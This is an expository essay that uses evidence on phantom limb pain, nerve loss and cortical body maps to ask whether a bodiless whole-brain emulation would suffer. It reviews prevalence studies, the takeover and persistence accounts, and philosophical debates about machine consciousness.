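# Phantom limb pain and loss of nerve input as guides to what a brain emulation without a body would feel

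## Background on phantom limbs, lost nerve input and brain emulation

A phantom limb is an arm or leg that a person still feels after losing it. Most amputees have one, and a majority feel pain in it. *Pain without presence* (Wu, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French barber-surgeon Ambroise Paré described this pain in 1551 in soldiers who had lost limbs in battle, and that the neurologist Silas Weir Mitchell added much to the understanding of it during the American Civil War. Similar pain can follow the loss of an eye, a breast or a tooth. People with severed nerves or an injured spinal cord may also feel pain in a hand or foot that is still attached but no longer sends signals to the brain.

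A brain emulation is a computer model, so far hypothetical in the human case, that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. It might have no body, or only a crude simulated one. For the brain, that would be something like losing every limb at once, along with the lungs, heart and gut, so people who have lost part of their body are the obvious source of evidence about what an emulation would feel. How far this evidence applies to emulations depends on what causes phantom pain. Schone, Baker and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Making sense of phantom limb pain* that the field has no consensus on the cause after nearly 75 years of research.

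### Phantom sensation, phantom pain and residual limb pain

Aternali, Lumsden-Ruegg and colleagues (2024), in *Case Report*, interviewed a 35-year-old man who had lost his right leg above the knee in a road collision about four years earlier. He still feels the foot, but it now seems to be at his thigh, partly inside the stump. Much of the time he notices a light pressure around it, as if it were "under water", which he rates at 1 on a scale where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Any feeling in a body part that is missing or cut off from the brain, painful or not, is called a phantom sensation.

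About once a month he feels something much worse, an "electric zapper" on the missing foot every 30 to 60 seconds for roughly a day. He rates it at 9 or 10 and cannot sleep through it. This is phantom pain, which is pain felt in the missing part. On active days he gets a milder form that feels like an open blister being rubbed. Residual limb pain is pain in the stump. He told the interviewers that he had had no significant residual limb pain since the wound healed, apart from occasional trouble with his prosthesis.

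These distinctions are less clear in people's answers than in the definitions. A month before the interview, the same man had rated his residual limb pain over the past week at 5 out of 10, the same as his phantom pain. Schone and colleagues find the border between painful and non-painful phantoms similarly unclear, since two amputees can describe the same itch and only one of them will call it pain. The terms are still worth keeping apart, because residual limb pain may come from a bad scar, a bone spur or a trapped nerve in the stump, and an emulation has no stump.

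### How common they are

The most useful single estimate of how common phantom limb pain is among amputees is 64%, which Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020) reached in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* by pooling 39 data sets on 12,738 people. Non-painful phantom sensations are more common, and Schone and colleagues estimate that about 80% of amputees have them. List, Klieverik and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of residual limb pain and neuromas after upper extremity amputation*, give a pooled figure of 58% for residual limb pain after the loss of an arm.

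Few studies measure phantom pain, non-painful phantom sensation and residual limb (stump) pain in the same people. *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* (Nees, Matt and colleagues, 2024) did so using Heidelberg University Hospital's registry of leg amputees. It found phantom pain in 58%, non-painful phantom sensation in 66% and stump pain in 46%, and about 85% had at least one of the three. Phantom pain and stump pain often occur together, but not always. Of the 282 leg amputees in *Identifying discriminant factors between phantom limb pain, residual limb pain, and both* (2024), 31% had both, 27% had only phantom pain and 10% had only stump pain. Stump pain can't explain the phantom pain of people who have no stump pain, though a cut nerve in a painless stump could still cause the pain they feel in the missing foot.

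The average of 64% seems fairly reliable, since the four studies with the lowest risk of bias alone gave 63%. The wide range is harder to explain, with individual studies in the pool running from 27% to 86%. *A systematic review of the prevalence of postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* (2023), which covered military personnel, found reports from 2% to 91%.

Much of this probably depends on what researchers ask. The man with the electric zapper could truthfully say no if someone asked on a quiet morning whether he had phantom pain right now. He would say yes if asked about the past month, and for the rest of his life he would say yes if asked whether he had ever had it. Schone and colleagues complain that researchers seldom distinguish these time windows. The military review supports their complaint. Of the 27 studies that gave a figure for phantom pain, only 10 defined it and only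 one specified the period it covered.

Estimates of phantom pain also depend on who is surveyed. Studies that recruit from clinics miss amputees who no longer need care, and several surveys find more phantom pain after the loss of a leg than of an arm. Limakatso and colleagues also found a lower rate in developing countries (54%) than in developed ones (67%). In a survey in Bahrain, only 1 of 45 leg amputees reported phantom pain, and Schone and colleagues suggest that in some places people don't report it for fear of seeming mentally ill. The pattern by country is uncertain, however. The group that reported the 64% figure later surveyed amputees by telephone in two South African provinces, and 72% of respondents reported phantom pain (in a paper also titled *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, 2024).

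Roughly six amputees in ten have phantom pain at least some of the time, and for many of them it is not severe. In one survey that Schone and colleagues cite, 42% rated their phantom pain at zero, 9% as mild, 32% as moderate and 17% as severe. Any theory on which lost input is enough to cause pain has to explain why a large minority of these people, who had all lost a limb and its signals, felt no pain in it.

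### From the skin to the cortex

When someone brushes the sole of a healthy foot, receptors in the skin turn the touch into electrical impulses in a sensory nerve fibre. The fibre belongs to a nerve cell whose cell body is in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord. Each of these cells has one branch that runs out to the body and another that enters the cord through the dorsal root, the bundle of sensory fibres at that level.

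StatPearls, an online medical reference, describes the rest of the route. Inside the cord, the fibre gives off small side branches that serve reflexes, but its main branch climbs the back of the cord, in a tract called the dorsal columns, to the lower brainstem without a relay. A single cell therefore carries the signal from the foot to the base of the skull. There a second cell takes over, crosses to the other side and runs up to the thalamus, a relay hub deep in the brain. A third carries the signal to the primary somatosensory cortex, or S1, the strip of brain surface with the most detailed map of touch. The fibres keep their order along the whole route, which is why S1 contains a body map, an orderly layout of body parts.

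Signals of damage take another route. They start in nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to intense heat, pressure or chemicals. Their first relay is where they enter the spinal cord, in the dorsal horn, the grey matter at the back of the cord. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, describe the dorsal horn as a network of excitatory and inhibitory cells whose balance determines how much goes on to the brain. Several tracts then carry the signals upwards. The best known, the spinothalamic tract, also carries temperature and, according to StatPearls, crude touch and pressure. Other tracts end in the brainstem, which sends signals back down that strengthen or weaken what the dorsal horn passes on.

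Deafferentation is the loss of afferent signals, which travel from the body towards the brain. Which signals are lost depends on where the pathway is broken.

An amputation removes the skin receptors and the outer end of each nerve fibre, but many ganglion cells survive and stay connected to the spinal cord, as *Rethinking the causes of pain in herpes zoster and postherpetic neuralgia* (2018) points out. Tapping the cut end of a nerve hurts amputees, which shows that the connection survives. The injured cells often begin to fire on their own, so the cord may receive more input after the injury than before. For this reason, the 2018 paper does not call a cut nerve deafferentation and reserves the word for breaks between the ganglion and the cord. Most writers use the term more loosely. *Reorganization of the Intact Somatosensory Cortex Immediately after Spinal Cord Injury* (2013), for example,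 applies it to amputation, spinal injury and stroke. The broad sense is more convenient here, but the stricter one marks a real difference, because an amputee's brain may still receive signals from the nerves that served the lost leg.

When an accident tears out a dorsal root or a surgeon cuts it, the cord does lose that input, but its neurons still fire. *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks* (2016) reports that in three newborn rats, firing in the sensory part of the cord dropped to 39% of its earlier rate after researchers cut the small roots that fed it, with wide variation between recordings. Three newborn rats are weak evidence about adult humans, but the result fits the general picture of neurons that stay active without a stimulus.

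A cut through the dorsal columns at the neck removes fine touch but spares the main route for damage signals. *The effect of dorsal column lesions in the primary somatosensory cortex* (2023) followed adult rats for three weeks to 18 months after such a cut. The brainstem relays stayed largely inactive. So did the S1 areas for the forepaw, hindlimb and trunk, although a few sites there responded to the upper arm, whose fibres the cut had spared. A complete break in a human spinal cord stops damage signals as well as touch from everything below it.

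None of these injuries destroys the cells in the thalamus and S1 that served the missing body part. The cells lose their usual input, and researchers disagree about whether they then start serving neighbouring body parts.

An emulation of the brain alone would have no ganglia, dorsal horn or cut nerves, so it would have less of the nervous system than any of these patients, even one with a severed spinal cord. If phantom pain depends on the surviving nerve cells outside the brain, the emulation might not feel it.

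### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Nociception is the nervous system's response to a damaging stimulus. Much of it goes unnoticed, as when a person shifts position in a chair before feeling any discomfort, so activity in a nociceptor is not in itself pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the field's main professional body, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either goes with real or threatened harm to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does.

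The second half of that definition covers phantom pain, since a missing foot has no tissue to damage. The definition dates from 2020, and the 1979 version referred instead to experiences "described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the task force dropped that phrase because it seemed to require speech, which would exclude infants and animals. Three philosophers whom the task force consulted, Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, made a more basic objection, that the old wording confused the question of what it is to be in pain with the question of how anyone else can tell. Both questions would arise for an emulation, and answering the second would not settle the first.

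The notes to the definition add that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Van Strien and Hollmann give phantom pain as their example of pain that need not result from nociception. A missing foot can't send signals, but the severed fibres that once served it may still be firing, so the example doesn't show that the brain makes the pain unaided. Phantom pain usually counts as neuropathic pain, meaning pain caused by damage to or disease of the sensory nervous system, and Aternali and colleagues' patient gave answers on a screening questionnaire that fit that description.

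The brain has no pain centre. Earlier researchers spoke of a "pain matrix", a fixed set of regions that produced pain together. On the current view, which van Strien and Hollmann summarise, pain arises from shifting activity across many regions that all do other things too, and people often still feel pain after substantial damage to the pathways between thalamus and cortex. So there is no known region that could be left out of an emulation to make it painless.

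### What an emulation is, and how far off

The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who drew up a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it gets the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

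Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would instead retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A language model trained on the diary of the man with the phantom foot would complain about an electric zapper because the diary is full of such complaints, so its output would not be evidence that anything hurt. If an emulation of his brain made the same complaints, it would be because the brain activity that caused his was running again. That makes the emulation's reports much harder to dismiss, but it does not prove that an emulation feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside.

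Nobody knows what level of detail a faithful emulation needs. It may need only neurons and their connections, or also hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and individual molecules. Experts also disagree about whether it needs the body. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation from its faithfulness, which is a matter of degree. A model could meet the minimum and still reproduce pain inaccurately.

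No emulation of a human brain exists. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of a small worm and the adult fruit fly, and models built on them reproduce some behaviour and some known circuit activity. No one has yet done this for a mammal. As of September 2025, no method had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving single impulses, and the best recordings in mice reached about a million neurons of the cortex. Computer clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these use heavily simplified neurons and do not copy any particular person's brain.

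All claims about what a human emulation would feel are therefore inferred from people and animals with bodies and from much simpler networks. These inferences are reliable only to the extent that the emulation reproduces the causes of what patients feel. One known gap for pain is that current brain models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. In a living brain, this signalling includes the opioid and serotonin systems, which can increase or reduce pain.

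## The argument that an emulation without its body would suffer

The case for expecting an emulation to suffer without its body has five premises.

1. An emulation keeps the body map of the brain it copies.
2. A body map that receives no input goes on producing sensations of the missing part.
3. These sensations are often painful, and the pain needs nothing that the copy leaves out.
4. The emulation reproduces the processes responsible for the pain.
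5. When those processes run in software, someone feels the result.

If all five are true, the copy of a healthy person could have phantom pain in its missing hands and feet, even though the original person still has theirs. It might not, since more than a third of amputees have no phantom pain.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about where the cause of the pain lies. If a cut nerve in the stump causes the pain, a copy of the brain alone would not include the cause. Premise 4 is about the model's accuracy. A model could include the right part of the brain and still simulate it incorrectly, for example by omitting the chemical signals that increase or reduce pain.

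### Four test cases

"Without its body" could describe several quite different systems, and the premises suit some of them better than others.

The no-input emulation (case A) is a copy of a healthy adult brain that receives no signals from any body. Premise 1 seems to hold, at least at first, because the original had all its limbs and a normal body map. Premise 3 is more doubtful because the original had no injured nerves, so any pain would have to come from the brain's response to the missing input. Case A also differs most from an amputee, who has lost only one part of the body.

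The crude-body emulation (case B) is the same copy with a simplified simulated body that has coarse touch and no inner organs. Premise 2 is harder to defend here, because the hand area of the emulation's map does receive input, and even poor input might be enough to prevent a phantom. The emulation still receives no input from a heart, lungs or gut, so for those organs it is in the same position as the no-input emulation.

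In the mismatched-body emulation (case C), a copy of an amputee or a person in pain gets a complete simulated body. Premise 2 no longer applies in its usual form, since the missing part is back. Suppose someone copied the man with the electric zapper and gave the copy a right foot. If a damaged nerve in his thigh causes the zaps, they should stop. If years of pain have changed his brain, the copy might inherit the change and feel zaps in a healthy foot. This case therefore mostly tests premise 3.

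The never-embodied network (case D) is a brain-like network that developed in software without a body. It isn't strictly an emulation, because it isn't a copy of anyone. Premise 1 fails unless such a network can form a body map without a body, and premise 4 refers to an original, which this network lacks. The closest human evidence comes from people born without a limb.

### Would anyone feel it?

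All four cases depend on premise 5, which no study of amputees can test. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a rule for acting under this uncertainty. He considered the moral status of emulated animals uncertain, so he suggested judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his rule, which is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it the same way. Under this rule, if pinching a rat's tail hurts the rat, researchers should treat the matching signal in an emulated rat as if it hurt too.

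The rule is weaker than premise 5, since it requires only that the emulation might feel something. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a passage in which Sandberg lists physicalism, functionalism and "non-organicism" among the assumptions behind brain emulation. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Non-organicism holds that modellers can copy a brain by understanding its parts and their interactions, without understanding the whole. Sandberg describes emulation as a programme for testing such assumptions empirically. That seems optimistic for functionalism about feelings, because a successful emulation would complain of pain exactly as the original did, whether or not it felt any.

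BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a sick human, it is wrong to do so to an equally sick emulation. Researchers might then accumulate emulation "patients" they could not cure and should not switch off, including any with untreatable phantom pain. Pausing the emulations might avoid this. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that emulations can be stopped and later restored from a backup.

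Some philosophers doubt that functionalism applies to feelings. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, finds it convincing for beliefs, because a state that perception never caused and that played no part in reasoning or action could hardly be a belief. He finds it much less convincing for experiences such as seeing green. Pain seems to be a mixture of the two. Much of it consists in what it does, since it grabs attention and makes people protect the part that hurts, but the feeling is what patients want to be rid of. In Chomanski's summary, Mandelbaum raises the possibility that feeling depends on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation would need to include detail below the level of the whole neuron, which is more than proponents of emulation usually think necessary.

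The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a broader case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Part of his argument is about the limits of digital computation. Only the order of the steps matters in an algorithm, whereas a brain may depend on precise timing, continuous electric fields and freely diffusing neurotransmitters, which a computer can approximate but generally can't reproduce exactly. Other biological functions, such as digestion, need particular materials. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a podcast interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, so that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the other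 part of his argument, which is about life itself, as the claim that consciousness exists to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself going.

Seth thinks a conscious artefact would probably have to be more like a living thing than today's computers are, though he allows that life need not be carbon-based. He does not claim to have shown that a conscious artefact is impossible.

Much of this debate is about chatbots, and some of the arguments don't carry over to emulations. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, has lost ground now that systems pass the Turing test without being conscious. But a language model only imitates what people write. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions that such models lack features of the circuits linking thalamus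 and cortex that neuroscientists associate with consciousness in mammals, but a good emulation would reproduce how those circuits work. This leaves the narrower objection that an emulation has the right organisation but is made of the wrong material or isn't alive.

Both sides argue from examples of simulation. Simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose, because that takes the chemistry of a real chloroplast. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts that if consciousness depends on molecular biochemistry, digital copies would not be conscious, for the same reason. But a contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator does add. The two sides disagree over whether pain is more like glucose or more like a sum, and the examples don't settle that.

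*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes a position in between. Simulated water can make a simulated body float and dissolve simulated salt, although it wets nothing outside the simulation. A simulated brain might likewise be conscious, but only if the physical activity of the machine running it has the relevant organisation. A machine that could merely be described as running the right program would not qualify. If this is correct, the same emulation might feel pain on one kind of computer and nothing on another.

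In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them too.

Whether an emulation without a body could feel anything depends partly on which version of the biological view is right. If consciousness requires biological material, no digital emulation feels anything. Another version, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls "organismic functionalism", holds that consciousness requires organism-like functions, such as self-maintenance and interoception, the sensing of the body's inner state. On this view, the no-input emulation might feel nothing because it has no body to regulate, and engineers who gave it a simulated heart and lungs to spare it phantom pain might make it able to suffer. It's unclear what this view implies for a copied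 brain that still contains all the circuits for regulating a body and keeps trying to regulate one that isn't there.

Premise 5 therefore remains unsettled. If it is false, the emulation feels no pleasure either. Anyone who hopes to live on happily as an emulation has already accepted the premise, so they can't use Seth's doubts to dismiss phantom pain. For people deciding whether to run an emulation, Sandberg's rule seems sensible, even if the problem of incurable patients shows that it has drawbacks. Chomanski reports that several philosophers worry researchers could create suffering on an enormous scale without being able to detect it. That would be a worse mistake than giving a body to something that feels nothing.

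### Losing one limb and losing everything

Even if premise 5 is true, an amputee is an imperfect guide to a no-input emulation. The man with the phantom foot lost one leg. He can still feel the other, see his stump, hear people talk and notice his own breathing, none of which the emulation could do.

People with a spinal cord injury high in the neck come closer to the state of an emulation with no input from a body. But Andy McKenzie's essay *Embodied Brain* points out that some nerves reach the brain without passing through the spinal cord. One is the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the throat, heart and other organs, and keeps working after the cord is cut. Damage to the brainstem centres of the vagus on both sides is fatal because it paralyses the larynx and disturbs the heartbeat. The patients most comparable to such an emulation therefore mostly don't survive to describe what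 they feel.

McKenzie concedes that losing every input at once may differ from losing one, and that no real-world case settles the matter. He still considers the uncertainty very low, because the brain's sensory and motor areas are laid out in a known order, so future engineers would know where to attach new inputs and outputs. This is a good reason to expect that a new body could work, but it doesn't show what an emulation would feel before it got one.

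Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, cite a 1966 study as evidence that sensory or motor deprivation impairs thinking and perception within a few days. People in such experiments still breathe and feel the bed, so the complete loss of input in an emulation without a body might do more harm, or do it faster. These deficits are not pain, however. An emulation whose perception was breaking down might also feel pain more or less strongly than an alert amputee, and nobody knows which.

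The pain of losing a whole body can't be estimated by multiplying the pain of one lost leg by the number of missing parts, because it depends on what causes phantom limb pain. Perhaps neurons that lose their input become overexcitable and produce pain by themselves, in which case an emulation with no input could hurt all over. Perhaps the pain arises when neighbouring body parts take over the missing limb's area of the brain's body map, but the emulation's map would have no active areas to take over the silent ones. If the pain comes from injured nerves in the stump, the emulation would lack that cause too, since it has no stump or injured nerves.

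Losing the body might also change the emotional side of pain. McKenzie mentions a suggestion that people with spinal injuries experience emotions differently because their brains receive less feedback from bodily arousal. An emulation that can't feel its heart pound might be less distressed by pain, or the missing heartbeat might terrify it. The suggestion is too tentative to support either prediction.

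The emulation would be better off than the amputee in two respects. Its loss need not involve a wound, and its operators could try to reverse it by supplying the missing signals. But it would depend entirely on them for these signals. Chomanski uses a definition on which someone is vulnerable to another person if they need something that only that person can provide and is free to withhold. The emulation's need for signals from a body would clearly fit this definition.

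### How good a body would have to be

The obvious remedy is to give the emulation a body, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a debate about how good that body has to be. One side argues for a faithful copy of the original, because people tune their movements to the length of their own limbs and the pull of their muscles, and some of that learning is in the spinal cord. Hormones and other body chemistry also constantly affect mood and drives, so an emulation with the wrong chemistry might not have the temperament of the person it copies.

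Others argue that an emulation would need only a good-enough body. McKenzie separates lasting traits, such as memories and personality, from passing states, such as moods. People receive new hearts, cochlear implants and thyroid pills without anyone thinking they have become someone else. He concludes that a brain needs a body as walking needs legs, which can be replaced. Mandelbaum also thinks the body is a small obstacle, because if engineers can copy an entire brain, providing inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with should be comparatively easy.

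Zanichelli and colleagues cite Sandberg and Bostrom for much of the case for a faithful body, but the 2008 roadmap sets a lower standard for early emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulated body "adequate" if it gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, and "convincing" if it feels nearly or exactly like the original. They think early emulations need only an adequate body, though they expect trouble at the start. An emulation with a generic spinal cord in place of its own might be essentially paralysed for what felt like months while it adapted. During that time it would resemble someone recovering from a spinal injury, and such people can feel pain in the parts they can't move.

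Most of this debate is about whether the emulation would work and whether it would be the same person, but an emulation could meet both conditions and still be in pain. In McKenzie's terms, phantom pain is a state rather than a trait, even when it lasts for life, so a replacement body could preserve all of a person's traits and still leave them in agony. An adequate body would not rule out pain either, since an amputee can walk to work on a good prosthesis while feeling burning pain in the missing foot.

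Sandberg and Bostrom come closest to the problem when they discuss the emulation's surroundings. They say that a convincing environment might be necessary for the long-term mental well-being of emulated people, because a merely adequate one would probably feel confining or understimulating. The same reasoning should apply to the body, and more strongly if missing bodily signals cause pain as well as boredom.

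None of these writers recommends leaving a human emulation without a body for long. Sandberg and Bostrom think a simulated body is optional at first, unless the brain needs one to keep functioning, but important in the long run. McKenzie finds it hard to imagine a brain working anywhere near its best without one. Some philosophers go further and treat the body as part of the mind. Mandelbaum notes that, on this view, a brain in a vat would not be enough for cognition. If these philosophers are right, the emulation with no input might not suffer, but only because it would have no working mind.

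Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better simulated bodies will let researchers settle the debate by experiment. That may work for movement and memory, but an experiment to find out how crude a simulated body can be without causing pain might itself cause the emulation pain.

### Evidence that would test premises 1 to 4

Researchers can study the other premises in people and in simple networks, without building an emulation. For premise 1, the best evidence would come from scanning the same people before and after an amputation to see whether the map of the lost limb survives. An emulation would start with an intact map, but that would help the argument only if the map persisted after the input stopped.

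Evidence from people born without a limb is relevant to premise 2. If some of them feel the missing limb, a body map can produce sensations of a part that never sent it input, and even the network that never had a body might have phantom sensations.

Nerve blocks can test premise 3 directly. If numbing the stump or the dorsal root ganglion abolishes phantom pain, the pain generator (the place whose activity starts the pain and whose silencing stops it) is probably outside the brain, and the copy would not include it. Pain felt below the break in people with a completely severed spinal cord would instead suggest a generator in the brain, since nerves below the break can no longer send signals up the cord. Air hunger, the distressing feeling of not getting enough air, needs separate study because amputees keep their lungs.

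Premise 4 depends on what modellers include. Neurons can slowly become more sensitive when their input drops, a form of homeostatic plasticity, and this is one way a silent map might become painful. Simulated networks can show whether this rise in sensitivity happens without a body. An emulation that lacked such slow changes might be unable to develop phantom pain over weeks, though it might still inherit pain that the original already had. The simplified models that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs leave out long-term plasticity, so they cannot form new memories.

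## What happens to the brain's map of a lost limb

Premise 1 holds only if the body map persists after its input stops. For decades, most neuroscientists thought it didn't. According to the takeover account, the maps of neighbouring body parts spread into the lost limb's area of S1, and this causes phantom pain. According to the persistence account, the limb's map stays in place and the pain has some other cause.

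### Evidence for takeover

The takeover account came from experiments on monkeys. After an adult monkey lost a finger, that finger's area of S1 responded to touch on the neighbouring fingers. In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues reported a much larger change in macaques that had lost nerve input from an arm. The hand area responded to touch on the face, which is next to the hand on the map.

Something similar seemed to happen in people. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described amputees who felt a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, as one would expect if signals from the face had begun to reach the old hand area. Pazzaglia, Leemhuis and colleagues (2019), in *The Homuncular Jigsaw*, report that touching body parts next to the missing limb on the brain's map causes phantom sensations in 60 to 95% of amputees. They also describe a patient with torn arm nerves who felt touches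 at different points on the ear as touches on different phantom fingers. The effect was gone four weeks after the injury.

These referred sensations are only weak evidence that the map in S1 has changed. Some amputees feel a touch on the foot or the other hand as a touch on the phantom, though neither is next to the missing hand on the map. Fibres from the face may also grow into the brainstem relay that serves the hand. Signals from the face would then enter the hand's pathway before they reached the cortex, and could produce the sensations without any change in S1 itself.

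Herta Flor and colleagues reported a link with pain in 1995. They touched the lips and remaining fingers of people who had lost an arm, and located the brain's responses by magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. According to *Assessment of cortical reorganization and preserved function in phantom limb pain* (Andoh, Milde and colleagues, 2020), the lips' position in S1 had shifted towards the hand area, and the closer it was, the worse the person's phantom pain. Some later studies found the same pattern when amputees moved their lips, but others did not.

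Flor's result is a correlation across people who had already lost their arms, so the shift might have caused the pain, the pain might have caused the shift, or something else might have caused both. The researchers also had to estimate where the missing hand's area was, since they couldn't touch the hand. *Theoretical foundations of Progressive Motor Training (PMT) for Phantom Limb Pain* (2026) argues that nobody has stated the takeover idea as a hypothesis with predictions that could prove it wrong. It also isn't obvious why a signal from the lips should hurt when it arrives in the hand area.

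### Evidence for persistence

None of these experiments tested the missing hand itself. Such a test is possible because many amputees can move their phantom fingers at will. Unlike imagining the movement, trying to move a phantom finger often makes muscles in the stump contract, and it produces different brain activity.

In *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016) used an unusually powerful scanner on two people who had lost their left hand 25 and 31 years earlier. When the participants moved their phantom fingers one after another, activity in S1 followed the normal order from thumb to little finger. Their maps were weaker and noisier than those of people with two hands, but the pattern of overlap between fingers was normal.

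A third amputee is more relevant to emulation because his brain and what was left of his arm were no longer in contact. His accident had torn the arm's nerves from the spinal cord. He couldn't feel even a sharp pinprick on the stump, and its muscles showed no activity when he moved the phantom. Yet after 31 years, he still had a finger map. Kikkert and colleagues think the motor areas may maintain it. When these areas send a command to move, they probably also send a copy to S1, where it produces activity resembling the feedback from a real movement. An emulation would include the motor areas, so trying to move might be enough to keep its hand map active without a body.

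The researchers chose all three for their exceptionally vivid phantoms. Of 22 amputees who could safely enter a scanner, only eight could vividly feel every phantom finger move. People with faint phantoms, or none, might not keep such detailed maps.

Evidence also links the surviving map to pain. In 2013 Tamar Makin and colleagues reported that the missing hand's area was more active during phantom movements in amputees with worse phantom pain. Kikkert, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand*, repeated the experiment with 27 arm amputees. The correlation was 0.49 overall, which means that differences in activity account for about a quarter of the variation in pain. It was 0.54 among the 16 who had not taken part in the original study. Non-painful phantom sensations did not explain the link, and the researchers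 found no sign that the lips' area of the map had moved into the hand's. They suspect that signals from the injured nerves keep the hand area active and also cause the pain.

Andoh, Flor and colleagues objected to how Makin's team had defined the hand area. The team had used the region active in both amputees and people with two hands, which might capture the original hand area but miss the area where the hand's representation had moved. Kikkert and colleagues responded in the 2018 study by defining the area from the amputees alone, and they still found the correlation, at 0.53.

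Andoh and colleagues then tested 20 amputees, half of them with phantom pain. Each moved the intact hand while watching a virtual hand move in place of the missing one. Pain was unrelated to activity in S1 and was related to activity in the motor cortex only when they used the shared definition of the hand area that they had criticised. An earlier study with a similar mirrored movement had found less pain in people whose missing-hand area was more active, the reverse of Makin's result. The correlations between maps and pain offered for either account seem to depend heavily on the task and the analysis, so the finger map's link with pain is less well established than its survival.

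### Three people scanned before and after amputation

All these human studies compared amputees with other people, so none could show what a person's map had looked like before amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned the same people before and after they lost an arm. They recruited 18 candidates over seven years, but only three completed the study because of illness, surgical complications and safety rules. One had malformed blood vessels in the upper arm, another had a slow-growing tumour, and the third had a rare disease that had caused repeated fractures.

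Each patient had two scans before surgery and more at three and six months after it. One returned at 18 months and another at five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans on a similar timetable, to show how much a map appears to vary without an amputation.

In the scanner, participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. Before surgery, they tapped the fingers of the affected hand in the air so that, like phantom fingers, they touched nothing. The researchers compared each finger's activity pattern before surgery with the pattern for the same phantom finger six months after surgery. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91, within the range for people who had kept their arms.

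They also trained a simple computer classifier on the scans from before surgery to tell which of two fingers a person was moving, then tested it on scans of phantom finger movements. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the person scanned at 18 months, about 89% for the person last scanned at six months and 67% for the person scanned at five years. That person had limited control of the fingers even before the amputation and also scored below normal then, so the 67% doesn't necessarily mean that the map had faded.

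Contrary to the takeover account, lip activity did not move into the hand area. Its centre stayed where it was, its border did not expand, and the hand area responded to lip movements no more than it did in people with both arms. A group of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar hand and lip maps, which suggests that the lack of takeover was not just because five years is too short.

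By the last scan, the fingers had become somewhat harder to tell apart in the brain maps of two of the three participants. Schone and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the long gap between scans, but they had no scans of other people taken 18 months or five years apart for comparison.

One of the three had a more elaborate amputation, in which surgeons connected the cut nerves to new muscles or grafts, and the other two had a standard one. According to the University of Cambridge, the woman who had the nerve surgery had substantial pain in the limb beforehand and now has none, while the other two still have phantom pain. The hand map was equally stable in all three. Since no takeover had occurred, the surgery could not have relieved her pain by reversing one.

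One patient's pain eased, but that doesn't show that the surgery worked. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), the neurophysiologist Juan de los Reyes Aguilar points out that her pain may have eased because the amputation removed a diseased arm. He notes that the other two patients' pain stayed the same or got worse, and that it changed from burning to cold pricks and itching, so something in their nerves or brains had changed even though the map had not.

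### How a mapping method can create apparent takeover

The monkey results may depend heavily on how the researchers drew their maps. They touched one body part after another, recorded from neurons in S1, and assigned each spot in S1 to the body part that produced the strongest response. But the areas that respond to different body parts overlap, and a spot that responds mainly to the hand may also respond weakly to the lips.

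Suppose that at one spot in the brain, a touch on the hand produces a response of 10 and a touch on the lips produces a response of 2. Researchers would map that spot as part of the hand area. After an amputation nobody can touch the hand, but a touch on the lips still produces a response of 2, so researchers would now map the spot as part of the lip area even though the brain has not changed.

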